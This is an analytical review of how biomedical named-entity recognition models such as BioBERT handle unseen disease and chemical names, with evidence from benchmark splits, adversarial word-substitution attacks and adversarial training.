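The annotators of BC5CDR and NCBI-Disease linked each mention to an identifier in a medical database, and different names for one disease share an identifier. Kim and Kang used these identifiers to sort the test mentions into three groups. Let E be the set of all names in the training set and C the set of all identifiers there. For a test mention with name e and identifier c, the groups are:

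Memorization = {e : e ∈ E, c ∈ C}

Synonym generalization = {e : e ∉ E, c ∈ C}

Concept generalization = {e : e ∉ E, c ∉ C}

If the training abstracts mention ibuprofen but never use its brand name Motrin, "Motrin" in a test abstract is a new synonym. A drug that the training abstracts don't mention under any name is a new concept, even if doctors have prescribed it for decades. Kim and Kang ignored capitals and punctuation when they compared names. On these collections, they also counted a name as seen if it occurred in training with a different identifier.

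| Test set | Seen names | New synonyms | New concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 62.4% | 20.4% | 17.2% |
| BC5CDR diseases | 63.4% | 20.8% | 15.7% |
| BC5CDR chemicals | 61.2% | 9.5% | 29.4% |

Kim and Kang list these figures under "Validation", but the columns of their table appear to be swapped. The counts add up to 960, 4,424 and 5,385 mentions, which are the official test-set sizes in the papers on *DNorm* and *Sieve-based coreference resolution*. Seen names make up more than 60% of the mentions in both columns.

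Most mentions use names that also appear in the training data, because common names recur, but most distinct names are new. *Effective Use of Bidirectional Language Modeling for Transfer Learning* (2017) reports that 232 of the 423 distinct disease names in the NCBI-Disease test set (55%) appear in neither the training set nor the development set.

Leaman and colleagues measured the overlap differently in 2026 and seem to reach a different conclusion. They report that the training and test sets of NCBI-Disease share only 19.6% of their concepts, and argue that the collection therefore tests whether a model can recognise new concepts. Their measure is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined:

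overlap = |train ∩ test| / |train ∪ test|

The 19.6% overlap is low partly because the training set is much larger than the test set. The *DNorm* paper reports 670 concepts in the training set and 203 in the test set, so the overlap couldn't exceed 30% even if every test concept also occurred in training. If Leaman and colleagues counted concepts in the same way when calculating the overlap, the two sets share about 143 concepts, or about 70% of those in the test set. That would be compatible with Kim and Kang's finding that only 17.2% of mentions refer to a new concept.

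Leaman and colleagues also found that concepts in NCBI-Disease have an average of 2.75 different names in the text, while those in BC5CDR have 2.47. The disease vocabulary that *DNorm* uses averages 5.72 names per concept. The benchmarks therefore seem to test only some of the names a disease can have, though the averages cover different sets of concepts.

### How many new names do models find?

Kim and Kang tested four encoders and two simple dictionaries. The first dictionary marks any text that matches a name from the training set. The second also marks synonyms that a medical database lists for those names. The table shows recall on BC5CDR diseases, in percent.

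| Model | All mentions | Seen names | New synonyms | New concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 87.3 | 93.1 | 78.3 | 75.7 |
| BlueBERT | 86.6 | 93.2 | 76.9 | 72.7 |
| BioBERT | 86.3 | 93.3 | 74.9 | 73.7 |
| BERT (general) | 81.4 | 91.5 | 64.0 | 63.4 |
| Dictionary with database synonyms | 67.8 | 96.0 | 32.9 | 0.0 |
| Dictionary of training names | 61.4 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The plain dictionary finds more of the seen names than any encoder does, so an encoder's advantage in recall comes entirely from new names. BioBERT also has higher precision than the dictionary (82.4% compared with 75.9%). BioBERT misses about 600 of the 4,424 disease mentions. Over two thirds of the missed mentions have new names, though new names make up only 37% of the test set.

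In both NCBI-Disease and BC5CDR chemicals, BioBERT misses new synonyms more often than new concepts, and seen names least often. In NCBI-Disease, it finds 95.5% of seen names, 84.1% of new concepts and 80.9% of new synonyms. For BC5CDR chemicals, the figures are 97.8%, 87.0% and 82.1%.

Biomedical pretraining helps mainly with new names. On disease names in BC5CDR, BioBERT's recall is higher than general BERT's by 1.8 percentage points for seen names, 10.9 points for new synonyms and 10.3 points for new concepts. In NCBI-Disease, about a third of the new-concept mentions are abbreviations, of which BioBERT finds 89.6% and BERT 65.2%.

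Kim and Kang conclude that benchmark scores overstate how well models generalize. Kühnel and Fluck (2022), in *We are not ready yet*, found that disease recognisers performed worse on COVID-19 preprints than on their usual test data. *HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition* (2024) reports that two widely used tools scored much lower on a different collection from the one used in their published evaluations. New names are only one possible reason for the lower scores, since annotation rules and writing styles also vary between collections.

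### Natural synonyms compared with substituted ones

Kim and Kang's results allow an estimate of how much of the loss in the substitution test comes from unfamiliar names alone. BlueBERT is the best model for this comparison because Araujo and colleagues published its recall as well as its F1 in 2020. If the program replaced every name in the test set with a new synonym no harder than natural ones, BlueBERT's recall should fall from its usual level to its level on natural new synonyms.

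| BlueBERT recall on BC5CDR | Diseases | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| All mentions, original text (Kim and Kang) | 86.6% | 92.9% |
| Natural new synonyms (Kim and Kang) | 76.9% | 81.6% |
| Expected loss | 9.7 points | 11.3 points |
| All mentions, original text (Araujo and colleagues) | 84.4% | 90.8% |
| All mentions after substitution (Araujo and colleagues) | 39.0% | 74.8% |
| Observed loss | 45.4 points | 16.0 points |
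| Expected loss as a share of observed loss | 21% | 71% |

Unfamiliar names would explain most of the loss on chemicals but only about a fifth of the loss on diseases. Even if every disease substitute were as hard to recognize as a new concept, the expected loss would be only 13.9 points, or 31% of the observed loss. Most of the loss on diseases therefore seems to come from other features of the substitutes, such as their greater length or unusual wording, or from doubtful entity boundaries in the answer key.

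Two other results support this conclusion. Substitution lowers BioBERT's F1 far more on BC5CDR diseases than on NCBI-Disease, yet its recall on natural new synonyms is only six points lower on BC5CDR, which suggests that the program chose harder substitutes for BC5CDR. BioBERT also beats general BERT by about 11 points of recall on natural new synonyms for BC5CDR diseases, but by only 3 points of F1 after substitution, down from 4.7 on the original text. If the substitutes resembled natural synonyms, biomedical pretraining should have helped more.

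The comparison has several limits:

- Kim and Kang used the large version of BlueBERT, while Araujo and colleagues used the smaller base version. Their recall on the original disease mentions differs by only 2.2 points, but the smaller model may be worse with new names.
- The program didn't replace every name. If BlueBERT still found 84.4% of the unchanged disease names, the program must have replaced at least 54% of them, and recall on the replaced names can't have exceeded 39.0%. Substituted names would then be even harder than the table suggests. The same applies to chemicals, so the 71% can't show that each chemical substitute was about as easy as a natural synonym.
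- Some natural "new synonyms" are probably small variations on seen names. Kim and Kang ignored capitals and punctuation but apparently not plural endings, so "seizure" would count as new if the training set had only "seizures". Substitutes with completely different wording could be harder without being wrong.
- Recall leaves out the many false alarms that BlueBERT made after substitution. Kim and Kang couldn't assign false alarms to one of their groups, so there is no natural figure to compare them with.

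Even with synonyms from a database, the second dictionary matched only 32.9% of the new disease synonyms in BC5CDR and 13.8% of those in NCBI-Disease. These results are consistent with the gaps that Blair and colleagues found in medical vocabularies.

### The usual label of a word

Kim and Kang examined 100 of BioBERT's errors on new disease names in BC5CDR. They attributed 36 of them to the labels that individual words usually have in the training set.

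One test abstract mentions "acute encephalopathy". In the training set, "encephalopathy" always has the label B, which marks the first word of a name. BioBERT gave it the same label in the test abstract, so it left "acute" out of the name.

Another sentence contains "anterior infarction (ANT-MI)" and "inferior infarction (INF-MI)". BioBERT found both full names but missed both abbreviations, even though each directly followed its full name. In the training set, "MI" is always the first word of a name, but here it comes after "ANT" or "INF". In a third sentence, BioBERT missed "epithelial defects". In the training set, "defects" is part of a disease name about 73% of the time, as in "birth defects", but "epithelial" appears only outside disease names.

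Relying on a word's usual label could also explain some failures on substituted names. For example, a model that does this with "warfarin" would start a new name at that word in "potassium warfarin". This is only an inference, because neither group examined BioBERT's or BlueBERT's predictions on individual substitutes.

### The usual shape of a name

Many disease names contain a familiar word such as "disease" or "syndrome". Kim and Kang suspected that models rely on such patterns, and tested this with "COVID-19", which looks unlike most disease names. They collected 5,000 sentences containing the name from PubMed abstracts and counted a mention as found if the model marked any span that included it, even if the span also included other words.

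BioBERT found 45.7% of the mentions after training on NCBI-Disease and only 3.4% after training on BC5CDR diseases. The other encoders did worse, with PubMedBERT, for example, finding 36.0% and 2.2%. Kim and Kang then changed the name in the test sentences or the examples in the training set.

| Change | Trained on NCBI-Disease | Trained on BC5CDR diseases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 3.4% |
| "COVID-19" becomes "COVID" in the test sentences | 85.8% | 55.1% |
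| One abbreviation in the training set becomes an invented one, such as "IST-5" | 51.0% | 14.8% |
| Ten abbreviations in the training set become invented ones | 56.6% | 27.6% |
| The model receives "COVID-19" as one word, not three | 54.1% | 15.4% |
| "EA-2" becomes "EA" in the training set | 11.2% | – |

The first change is the most informative because BioBERT found far more of the mentions when "COVID" replaced "COVID-19", although both names were equally new to the model and the surrounding words stayed the same. The last change shows that recall can depend heavily on a single training name. Removing the number from "EA-2", a disease name in NCBI-Disease with the same pattern as "COVID-19", cut recall by about three quarters.

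BC5CDR has no disease name made up of capitals followed by a number, as "COVID-19" is, but it does have chemicals with that pattern, such as "MK-486" and "FLA-63". Kim and Kang suggest that models trained on BC5CDR learn to treat anything with the pattern as a chemical. BioBERT still found only 12.7% of the COVID-19 mentions when they trained it on MedMentions, which has several times more disease mentions than BC5CDR.

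Kim and Kang argue that a lack of context didn't cause the misses, since BioBERT missed "COVID-19" even in phrases such as "treatment of COVID-19 patients with hypoxia". But the shape of the name probably doesn't fully explain them, because BioBERT trained on BC5CDR still missed 45% of the mentions when the name was simply "COVID".

### Training a model to rely less on shortcuts

Kim and Kang also tried a training method that reduces a model's reliance on the usual label of each word. They first count how often each word has each label in the training set:

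b(label) = occurrences of the word with that label / all occurrences of the word

During training, they combine these shares with the model's own probabilities p:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

The softmax function rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The training loss depends on the combined probability p̂, but only the model that produces p learns. At test time, the model uses p alone.

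Suppose a word is labeled B in 90% of its training occurrences and I or O in 5% each, and the model gives each label a probability of one third. In ordinary training, the loss is −ln(1/3), or 1.10, whichever label is correct. With the word counts added, the loss is 0.11 when the label is B and 3.00 when it is I. So the model learns little from the usual case, which the counts already predict, and much more from the exceptions.

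The table shows how this method changed BioBERT's scores, in percentage points. The first three columns are recall.

| Collection | Seen names | New synonyms | New concepts | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | −1.3 | +0.6 | +2.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| BC5CDR diseases | −0.9 | +2.2 | +1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| BC5CDR chemicals | −0.7 | +0.7 | +1.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

With the debiasing method, BioBERT found more new names in all three collections, but its overall F1 fell each time. The gains were also smaller than the error analysis might suggest. BioBERT misses about 25% of the new disease names in BC5CDR. If reliance on usual labels caused 36% of those misses, removing it completely would raise recall by about 9 points. The method raised it by only 1 to 2 points, so either it removes little of the bias or this reliance causes fewer errors than the sample suggests.

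The debiased model also made some new errors. Kim and Kang examined 100 BC5CDR disease cases that only the original model got right, and judged 23 of the debiased model's predictions abnormal. Fifteen, such as "Loss of" in "Loss of righting ability", weren't noun phrases. Five left out a word that belonged to the name, such as "syndrome", and three included stray punctuation.

The method did better on unusual disease names. Kim and Kang collected abstracts that mention eight rare diseases, including precocious puberty and VACTERL association, and found that debiasing raised BioBERT's recall by an average of 8.5 points. But they had chosen diseases that the original model failed to recognise in a written description, which may favour any alternative model. They also measured only recall, so the results don't show whether debiasing added false positives. On COVID-19, recall rose by just 1.6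 points.

Jeong and Kang (2021), in *Regularization for Long Named Entity Recognition*, point out that counts for whole words say nothing about words that are missing from the training set. Their method, RegLER, uses word pieces instead. It measures how strongly each piece is associated with a label:

PMI = log [P(piece, label) / (P(piece) × P(label))]

Dividing by P(label) adjusts for most tokens in these collections being outside any name. RegLER also weakens the correction for longer names. With BioBERT on NCBI-Disease, it raised recall by 2.8 points on new synonyms and 3.0 points on new concepts, with no loss on seen names, and F1 rose from 88.3 to 89.0. The recall gains on BC5CDR chemicals were smaller, at 0.9 and 1.3 points. Finding more new names therefore does not have to lower F1 the way it did in Kim and Kang's experiment.

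Broader training data may help too. *Augmenting Biomedical Named Entity Recognition with General-domain Resources* (2024) presents GERBERA, a model also trained on general-domain resources. On BC5CDR chemicals, GERBERA found 85.7% of new synonyms, compared with 81.6% for the existing tool BERN2. That was still almost 13 points below the 98.4% GERBERA found of names seen in training.

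## What happens when the changes are chosen to fool the model?

Replacing a single ordinary word near a disease name is often enough to make BioBERT miss the name, if a program chooses the replacement by checking how the model responds. In *Breaking BERT*, Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij of Leiden University ran this kind of attack on BERT, BioBERT and SciBERT. When they replaced words around the names with synonyms, BioBERT got 20.9% of the names in NCBI-Disease and 37.9% of those in BC5CDR completely wrong. When they replaced the name itself with another of the same type, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of names, but it had up to 50 tries at each one.

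### Average case and worst case

Araujo and colleagues altered their sentences at random, so their scores estimate how well a model does on an average altered sentence. An attack that searches for changes that fool the model measures the worst case, which is the share of names where at least one permitted change causes an error.

Changes chosen to fool the model can succeed far more often than random ones. Suppose there are 100 permitted ways to change a sentence, and 3 of them make the model miss the name. A random change then succeeds 3% of the time, while a search through all 100 always succeeds. The success rate of a searched attack therefore doesn't predict the error rate on ordinary text, which isn't written to fool the model, but the attack does show how small a harmful change can be. If a thorough search finds nothing, random changes of the same kind are unlikely to do damage.

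The search needs more access to the model than the random tests do. Dirkson and colleagues' program reads the raw score the model gives each possible label, though it doesn't use the model's weights.

### Why entity recognition is harder to attack

An attack is a fair test only if the correct answer is still known after the change. A text classifier gives one label to a whole text, and changing one word usually leaves that label correct. In entity recognition, every word has its own label, a sentence can contain several names, and changing one word can create or remove a name.

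Changing a word in a sentence can change the correct label, a problem that Yang, Wu and Zhao (2023) call label shift in *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference*. In one of their examples, an existing attack method replaces "Sydney" with "soccer" in a phrase about the 2000 Sydney Paralympics. If the model then stops marking a place name, the method counts this as a success, even though the model is right. Changing a word near the name can also change the correct label. In an example from *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition* (Chen, Neves and Solorio, 2023), "Wilson" changes from a company to a person when "guidance" replaces the nearby word "rackets".

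Dirkson and colleagues avoid most such cases by restricting what the program may change. Their context attack replaces only words that aren't part of any name, and their entity attack replaces a name only with another name of the same type. The program makes a separate altered sentence for each name, because two names in one sentence may depend on different words. It attacks only names that the model labelled correctly in the original sentence. The results are therefore shares of those names and can't be compared directly with the F1 scores in the stress tests.

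### How the context attack chooses a word

The program first ranks the words around a name by importance. It deletes one word at a time and measures how far the model's score for the correct label falls:

importance of w = correct label's score with w − correct label's score without w

If the deletion makes the model choose a wrong label, the program also adds the amount by which the wrong label's score rose. If a name has several words, it adds up the results for each one. It skips very common words such as "the".

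Take the sentence "The patient developed jaundice during treatment", where "jaundice" should have the label B-Disease. All the scores in this example are invented.

| Word deleted | Score for B-Disease | Score for O | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 1.0 | – |
| patient | 5.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| developed | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 + 2.0 = 5.5 |
| treatment | 5.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Without "developed", O has the higher score and the model misses the disease, so the program tries to replace that word first. It collects up to 50 synonyms from a set of word vectors whose makers had adjusted them to keep synonyms close together and opposites apart. Each synonym must then pass three filters:

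- Its vector must have a similarity of at least 0.5 to that of the original word. This lets "puss" replace "cat" but excludes "dustpan", which is also among the 50 nearest words.
- It must be the same part of speech.
- The new sentence must have a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns whole sentences into vectors.

The next table continues the invented example.

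| Synonym for "developed" | Sentence similarity | Score for B-Disease | Score for O | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acquired | .95 | 4.1 | 1.5 | Name still found |
| evolved | .91 | 2.0 | 2.9 | Name missed |
| contracted | .88 | 1.8 | 3.3 | Name missed |
| grew | .76 | – | – | Filtered out |

Two synonyms work, and the program picks "evolved" because that word keeps the sentence closer to the original. If neither had worked, the program would have kept the synonym that most lowered the score for the correct label and moved on to "patient". It continues until it has changed all the labels of the name or has no words left to try.

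The ranking step comes from TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers. *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (2021) also describes this attack.

### Results of the context attack

Dirkson and colleagues trained each model three times and attacked the names in about 500 test sentences from each collection. They counted a name as partly wrong if the model mislabelled at least half of it but not all.

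| Collection | Model | Completely wrong | Partly wrong | Surrounding words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | BERT | 20.2% | 29.3% | 12.4% |
| | BioBERT | 20.9% | 30.1% | 9.1% |
| | SciBERT | 26.4% | 39.0% | 8.7% |
| BC5CDR | BERT | 38.8% | 45.9% | 12.3% |
| | BioBERT | 37.9% | 44.8% | 9.8% |
| | SciBERT | 45.0% | 53.3% | 8.5% |

A single replacement was enough 65% of the time for BioBERT on one collection and 75% on the other, compared with 68% and 76% for SciBERT. The harmful changes were usually one or two words away from the name and often affected a verb. Many replaced a common word with a rare one, such as "healthy" with "salubrious".

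BERT was more vulnerable in longer sentences and in those with more replaceable words. Long sentences give the search more chances to succeed, which could explain part of this result, though the model may also be less accurate on long sentences.

Biomedical pretraining gave no clear protection, since BioBERT and general BERT differed by less than a point in complete failures. SciBERT did worse than both. Dirkson and colleagues suggest that its scientific vocabulary makes it more sensitive to everyday English synonyms, which is plausible because the program took its synonyms from general English. But SciBERT was also trained on different text, so the comparison can't show whether the vocabulary was the cause.

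Confusion between chemicals and diseases explains little of the difference in failure rates between BC5CDR and NCBI-Disease. A model can make this error on BC5CDR because it labels both types of name, but it accounted for only 13.5% of BioBERT's complete failures there. Without those cases, BioBERT's failure rate on BC5CDR would still be about 33%, compared with 21% on NCBI-Disease.

The partial failures are harder to interpret. Exact matching would count them as misses too, raising BioBERT's total to 51% on NCBI-Disease and 83% on BC5CDR. But a one-word name can't be partly wrong, so SciBERT's 53.3% partial failure rate on BC5CDR would require more than half of the names to have at least two words. That seems too high for a collection with so many one-word drug names. The researchers may have counted word pieces instead of words, so the complete failures are the safer figures to use.

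### Does the importance ranking matter?

Dirkson and colleagues tested whether the ranking helped by running the context attack without it on CoNLL-2003, the news collection. The rate of complete success fell from 37.3% to 9.5%, and partial success from 52.8% to 20.1%, which led them to conclude that the ranking is crucial.

The size of the fall is surprising because the program, as described, tries every eligible word until it succeeds, so removing the ranking should change only the order. Order can matter, since earlier replacements stay in the sentence, but it is hard to see how it could prevent three quarters of the successes. The version without ranking also changed half as many words (6.9% instead of 13.8%), so it may have stopped earlier or tried fewer words. If so, the 9.5% partly reflects a shorter search.

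Results from Chen, Neves and Solorio also suggest that ranking isn't always decisive. They replaced up to five words around the names in three general-domain collections, and BERT's F1 fell by roughly 10 to 20 points. The two most effective methods were choosing words at random and choosing them by their calculated influence on the model, though the random choices changed the meaning of the sentences more. Their program also picked each synonym at random, whereas Dirkson and colleagues' program tested every synonym on the model, which may contribute as much as the ranking. Neither group tested the ranking on medical text.

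### Replacing the name itself

For the entity attack, the program draws 50 random names of the same type from a list of all the names in the data. It discards those that make the sentence too different from the original and tries the rest. If the model mislabels at least one, the attack succeeds.

| Model | NCBI-Disease | BC5CDR |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| BioBERT | 99.2% | 99.4% |
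| SciBERT | 99.4% | 99.3% |

These figures do not mean that the models miss 99% of replacement names. If a model mislabels each candidate with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of an error on one candidate | Chance of at least one error in 50 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 99.5% |

An error rate of about 10% per candidate would thus be enough to produce the published results. BioBERT exceeded that rate on unaltered BC5CDR abstracts in Kim and Kang's test, missing 13.7% of the disease mentions. The 99% figure could therefore arise even if the replacement names were no harder to recognize than naturally occurring ones.

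Real tries aren't independent, because some sentences make a name easy to recognise whatever it is. In *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of extra tries on a different task. They took multiple-choice medical questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced one of the wrong options with a random drug or disease name. With disease names, a single try fooled one model, Flan-T5-xl, on 23.8% of the questions in one exam collection, and eight tries fooled it on 47.1%. The formula predicts 89% for eight tries. If names in medical sentences behave similarly, the average error rate behind the 99% must be higher than 10%, but the published results don't show how much higher. Counting how many of the candidates fail for each name would show this, and the program already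 produces nearly all the predictions needed for the count.

Dirkson and colleagues conclude that BERT models can't recognise names from context alone and depend strongly on names they have seen. The attack doesn't establish the first claim, because a model that fails once in 50 tries may still have used context in the other 49. Kim and Kang's results support the second claim. Dirkson and colleagues' finding that the successful replacements were significantly rarer in the training data than the original names also supports it, but less than it seems to. A few common names account for many of the mentions, so if the list contains each name once, a random draw will often be rarer than the original. Comparing the successful replacements with the unsuccessful ones would be a better test.

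In her thesis, *Knowledge discovery from patient forums*, Dirkson (2022) describes the attack as replacing names with rarer ones. The program didn't select names for rarity, so her description applies to the replacements that succeeded, not to how the program chose replacements.

### Are the altered sentences acceptable?

The filters let through both good and bad sentences. The October 2021 version of *Breaking BERT* gives examples from BC5CDR with the highest and lowest ratings for grammar.

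| Attack | Original | Replacement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | "of primary concern" | "of primary preoccupation" | 5 |
| Context | "Both drugs influence inositol metabolism" | "Both drugs implication inositol metabolism" | 1 |
| Entity | "high-dose MP" | "high-dose BEA" | 5 |
| Entity | "vomiting, jaundice" | "vomiting, arrhythmic" | 1 |

The last replacement is an adjective, so an annotator probably wouldn't mark it as a disease there. Other synonyms have the wrong sense, such as "sterling" for "pound" in "10 mg/pound".

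Four doctoral students with a background in linguistics, two for each collection, rated samples of the sentences on a five-point scale. These are the average ratings for BC5CDR.

| Sentences | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.43 | 4.78 |
| After the context attack | 3.86 | 4.35 |
| After the entity attack | 3.85 | 4.67 |

The researchers found a significant fall only for the context attack, although the first rater's average fell just as far after the entity attack. Agreement between the two raters was also low. Their weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was .177, compared with .353 for the news sentences. Dirkson and colleagues attribute the low agreement to how difficult biomedical text is for non-specialists.

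The ratings cover only grammar, and they suggest that most of the altered sentences were readable. No medical expert checked whether the sentences made sense or whether the labels were still right, so some of the apparent failures may be reasonable answers to bad sentences.

### BBAEG

*BBAEG* (Biomedical BERT-based Adversarial Example Generation; Mondal, 2021) searches for changes that fool the model and, unlike the context attack, uses medical synonyms. It targets text classification, where the model decides whether a sentence or tweet reports a harmful effect of a drug.

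The program ranks words by deleting them, much as the context attack does, and then tries three kinds of change in a fixed order:

1. It replaces drug and disease names with synonyms from medical databases, and ordinary words with words that BERT predicts for the same position. For example, "pulmonary eosinophilia" becomes "Loeffler Syndrome".
2. If that fails, it misspells the word, so that "clozapine" becomes "clpazoine", or adds extra characters.
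3. If that fails too, it writes numbers as words, so that "21-year-old" becomes "twenty-one-year-old".

The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

| Model | Published case reports: before | After | Tweets: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .85 | .54 | .83 | .44 |
| BioBERT | .87 | .45 | .86 | .37 |
| SciBERT | .88 | .50 | .85 | .38 |
| RoBERTa | .86 | .70 | .82 | .57 |

Guessing at random between the two possible answers would give an accuracy of about .50. BioBERT scores lower because the program keeps searching for a change that produces the wrong answer. The program changed only 7% of the words in the case reports and 13% of those in the tweets, whereas the random noise tests alter a third or more of the tokens.

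Mondal also checked the labels more directly than Dirkson and colleagues did, by having two biomedical experts classify samples of the altered texts. The experts were right on 90% of the case-report sentences and 94% of the tweets, so most of the altered texts still had a clear correct answer, even though BERT got about half of them wrong. The experts found the misspelled examples less natural than those with synonyms or written-out numbers.

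BBAEG can't be applied to entity recognition without changes. A synonym with more words than the original term would need new labels, as in the stress tests, and a word that BERT predicts could itself be a disease name. Adapting it would still be useful, because it would show whether medical synonyms chosen by search do more harm than the ones Araujo and colleagues' lookup returned.

### Searched attacks since 2022

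No attack that searches for changes that fool a biomedical entity recognition model appears to have been published since 2022. Newer attacks on entity recognition use general text, and some try to reduce label shift. *Adversarial named entity recognition with word attributions and disentanglement* (Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues) reports success rates similar to those of earlier methods, with fewer changes to the text.

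Yang and colleagues insert only one word. Their program copies the first or last word of a name to another place in the sentence, at least a few words away from any name. In one example, adding "Fischer" at the start of a sentence makes the model stop recognising "Paul Fischer" later in that sentence. The attack succeeded on 55% to 73% of English sentences and 85% to 93% of Chinese ones.

These rates include cases in which the model made no error on an existing name, because the program also counts a success if the label of the inserted word changes when a mask hides the original name. With the RoBERTa model on one English collection, 52.6% of names produced this effect, but only 17.1% changed the labels of existing names. The lower figure is closer to what Dirkson and colleagues measured.

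A similar attack might work on medical text, where Kim and Kang found that BioBERT relies on the usual labels of words such as "encephalopathy". A test could insert such a word far from a disease name in the same sentence and check whether BioBERT still labels the name correctly.

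## Does training on altered text restore performance?

Fine-tuning a model on altered sentences alongside the originals restores most of the score it loses to the same kind of change. In a 2021 study by Araujo and colleagues, this training raised BioBERT's F1 on BC5CDR diseases from .407 to .755 with keyboard noise, from .473 to .781 with swap noise and from .366 to .819 with synonyms. They tested each model only on the kind of change it had trained on. The synonym result is the hardest to interpret, because the program that inserted the synonyms probably used many of the same ones in both the training and the test sentences.

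### Before and after training

Araujo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the original training set plus a copy altered by the program that made the test set. They did this separately for keyboard noise, swap noise and synonyms. The table shows F1 on altered test sentences before and after this training, with the original clean score for comparison.

| Setting | Model | Clean | Keyboard | Swap | Synonyms |
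|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR chemicals | BioBERT | .937 | .745 → .888 | .635 → .899 | .770 → .910 |
| | BlueBERT | .901 | .583 → .820 | .708 → .656 | .739 → .890 |
| BC5CDR diseases | BioBERT | .863 | .407 → .755 | .473 → .781 | .366 → .819 |
| | BlueBERT | .838 | .368 → .717 | .441 → .759 | .362 → .814 |
| BC4CHEMD | BioBERT | .919 | .585 → .874 | .675 → .892 | .678 → .923 |
| | BlueBERT | .820 | .472 → .750 | .570 → .785 | .607 → .788 |
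| NCBI-Disease | BioBERT | .887 | .483 → .820 | .628 → .848 | .683 → .875 |
| | BlueBERT | .773 | .332 → .668 | .438 → .729 | .615 → .804 |

The share of the loss that training recovers is:

recovered = (score after − score before) / (clean score − score before)

Training on altered text recovers .348 of BioBERT's .456 loss on BC5CDR diseases with keyboard noise, or 76%. Averaged over the four settings, BioBERT recovers 80% of its loss with keyboard noise, 85% with swap noise and 93% with synonyms.

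Training on altered text raised the score in 71 of the study's 72 comparisons across six biomedical models. The exception is BlueBERT on chemicals with swap noise, whose score fell from .708 to .656. The possibly mislabelled noise columns could explain this, since Araujo and colleagues give the starting score as .583 in their 2020 paper, which would make .656 a gain. But they also report a fall from .728 to .638 for their second BlueBERT model on the same test, while BioBERT reached .899. Something may have gone wrong when they trained BlueBERT on swapped chemical text.

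The 2020 paper also reports precision and recall after training, which show what kinds of error disappear. The next table gives BlueBERT's results per 100 true disease names in BC5CDR.

| Altered text | Correct | Wrong marks | True names not matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard noise | 28 → 71 | 23 → 27 | 72 → 29 |
| Swap noise | 34 → 75 | 19 → 22 | 66 → 25 |
| Synonyms | 39 → 84 | 77 → 23 | 61 → 16 |

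After training on altered text, BlueBERT found diseases in misspelled text that it had previously missed, but it also produced a few more false alarms. On text with synonyms, false alarms fell by more than two thirds, so wrong entries would no longer be the majority in a database built from such text.

### Scores on clean text

Training on altered text would be less worthwhile if it lowered performance on unaltered text, so the next table shows F1 on the clean test sets after each kind of training.

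| Setting | Model | Original training | Keyboard noise added | Swap noise added | Synonyms added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR chemicals | BioBERT | .937 | .934 | .931 | .933 |
| | BlueBERT | .901 | .898 | .896 | .900 |
| BC5CDR diseases | BioBERT | .863 | .863 | .865 | .840 |
| | BlueBERT | .838 | .844 | .841 | .818 |
| BC4CHEMD | BioBERT | .919 | .920 | .922 | .919 |
| | BlueBERT | .820 | .819 | .818 | .820 |
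| NCBI-Disease | BioBERT | .887 | .886 | .872 | .874 |
| | BlueBERT | .773 | .789 | .784 | .773 |

Training on misspellings barely lowers BioBERT's scores, except for a 1.5-point drop on NCBI-Disease after training with swap noise. Training on synonyms lowers disease scores more. On BC5CDR diseases, BioBERT loses 2.3 points, and all six biomedical models lose between 0.7 and 3.4 points.

One likely reason is that some substitutes are bad training examples. A model trained on "heart conduction disorder" in place of "arrhythmia", or on names whose boundaries are unclear, may learn to label text in ways that break the annotators' rules. Pierre, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Driven Data Augmentation for Disease Name Recognition*, warn that synonym replacement can insert inappropriate terms or misalign the labels with the words. They instead use a large language model to rephrase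 whole documents.

The small gains on clean text are hard to attribute to the noise itself. Adding an altered copy doubles the size of the training set, and the researchers report 15 epochs for every run, so the retrained models probably received about twice as many weight updates. BlueBERT gained 1.6 points on clean NCBI-Disease sentences after keyboard training, but its original score there was suspiciously low, and longer training on clean text alone might have helped as much. The study did not test this, nor did it train a model on an equal amount of extra annotated text. These controls are unlikely to change the main result for misspellings, since more clean sentences would hardly double BioBERT's score on misspelled disease names.

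### Word2vec and ELMo

Word2vec recovers much less from misspellings than BioBERT does. The table gives the scores for the version trained on PubMed.

| Setting | Clean | Keyboard | Swap | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR chemicals | .873 | .231 → .467 | .238 → .598 | .719 → .883 |
| BC5CDR diseases | .788 | .132 → .303 | .133 → .482 | .351 → .787 |
| BC4CHEMD | .846 | .233 → .486 | .244 → .609 | .589 → .852 |
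| NCBI-Disease | .827 | .284 → .543 | .292 → .639 | .596 → .804 |

On average, training on altered text recovers 38% of the performance word2vec loses with keyboard noise, 59% with swap noise and almost all of it with synonyms. This makes sense because word2vec stores whole words. It can learn that "aicd", a misspelling of "acid", belongs to a chemical name if it occurs in the altered training set, but that doesn't help it recognize other misspellings such as "avid" or "scid".

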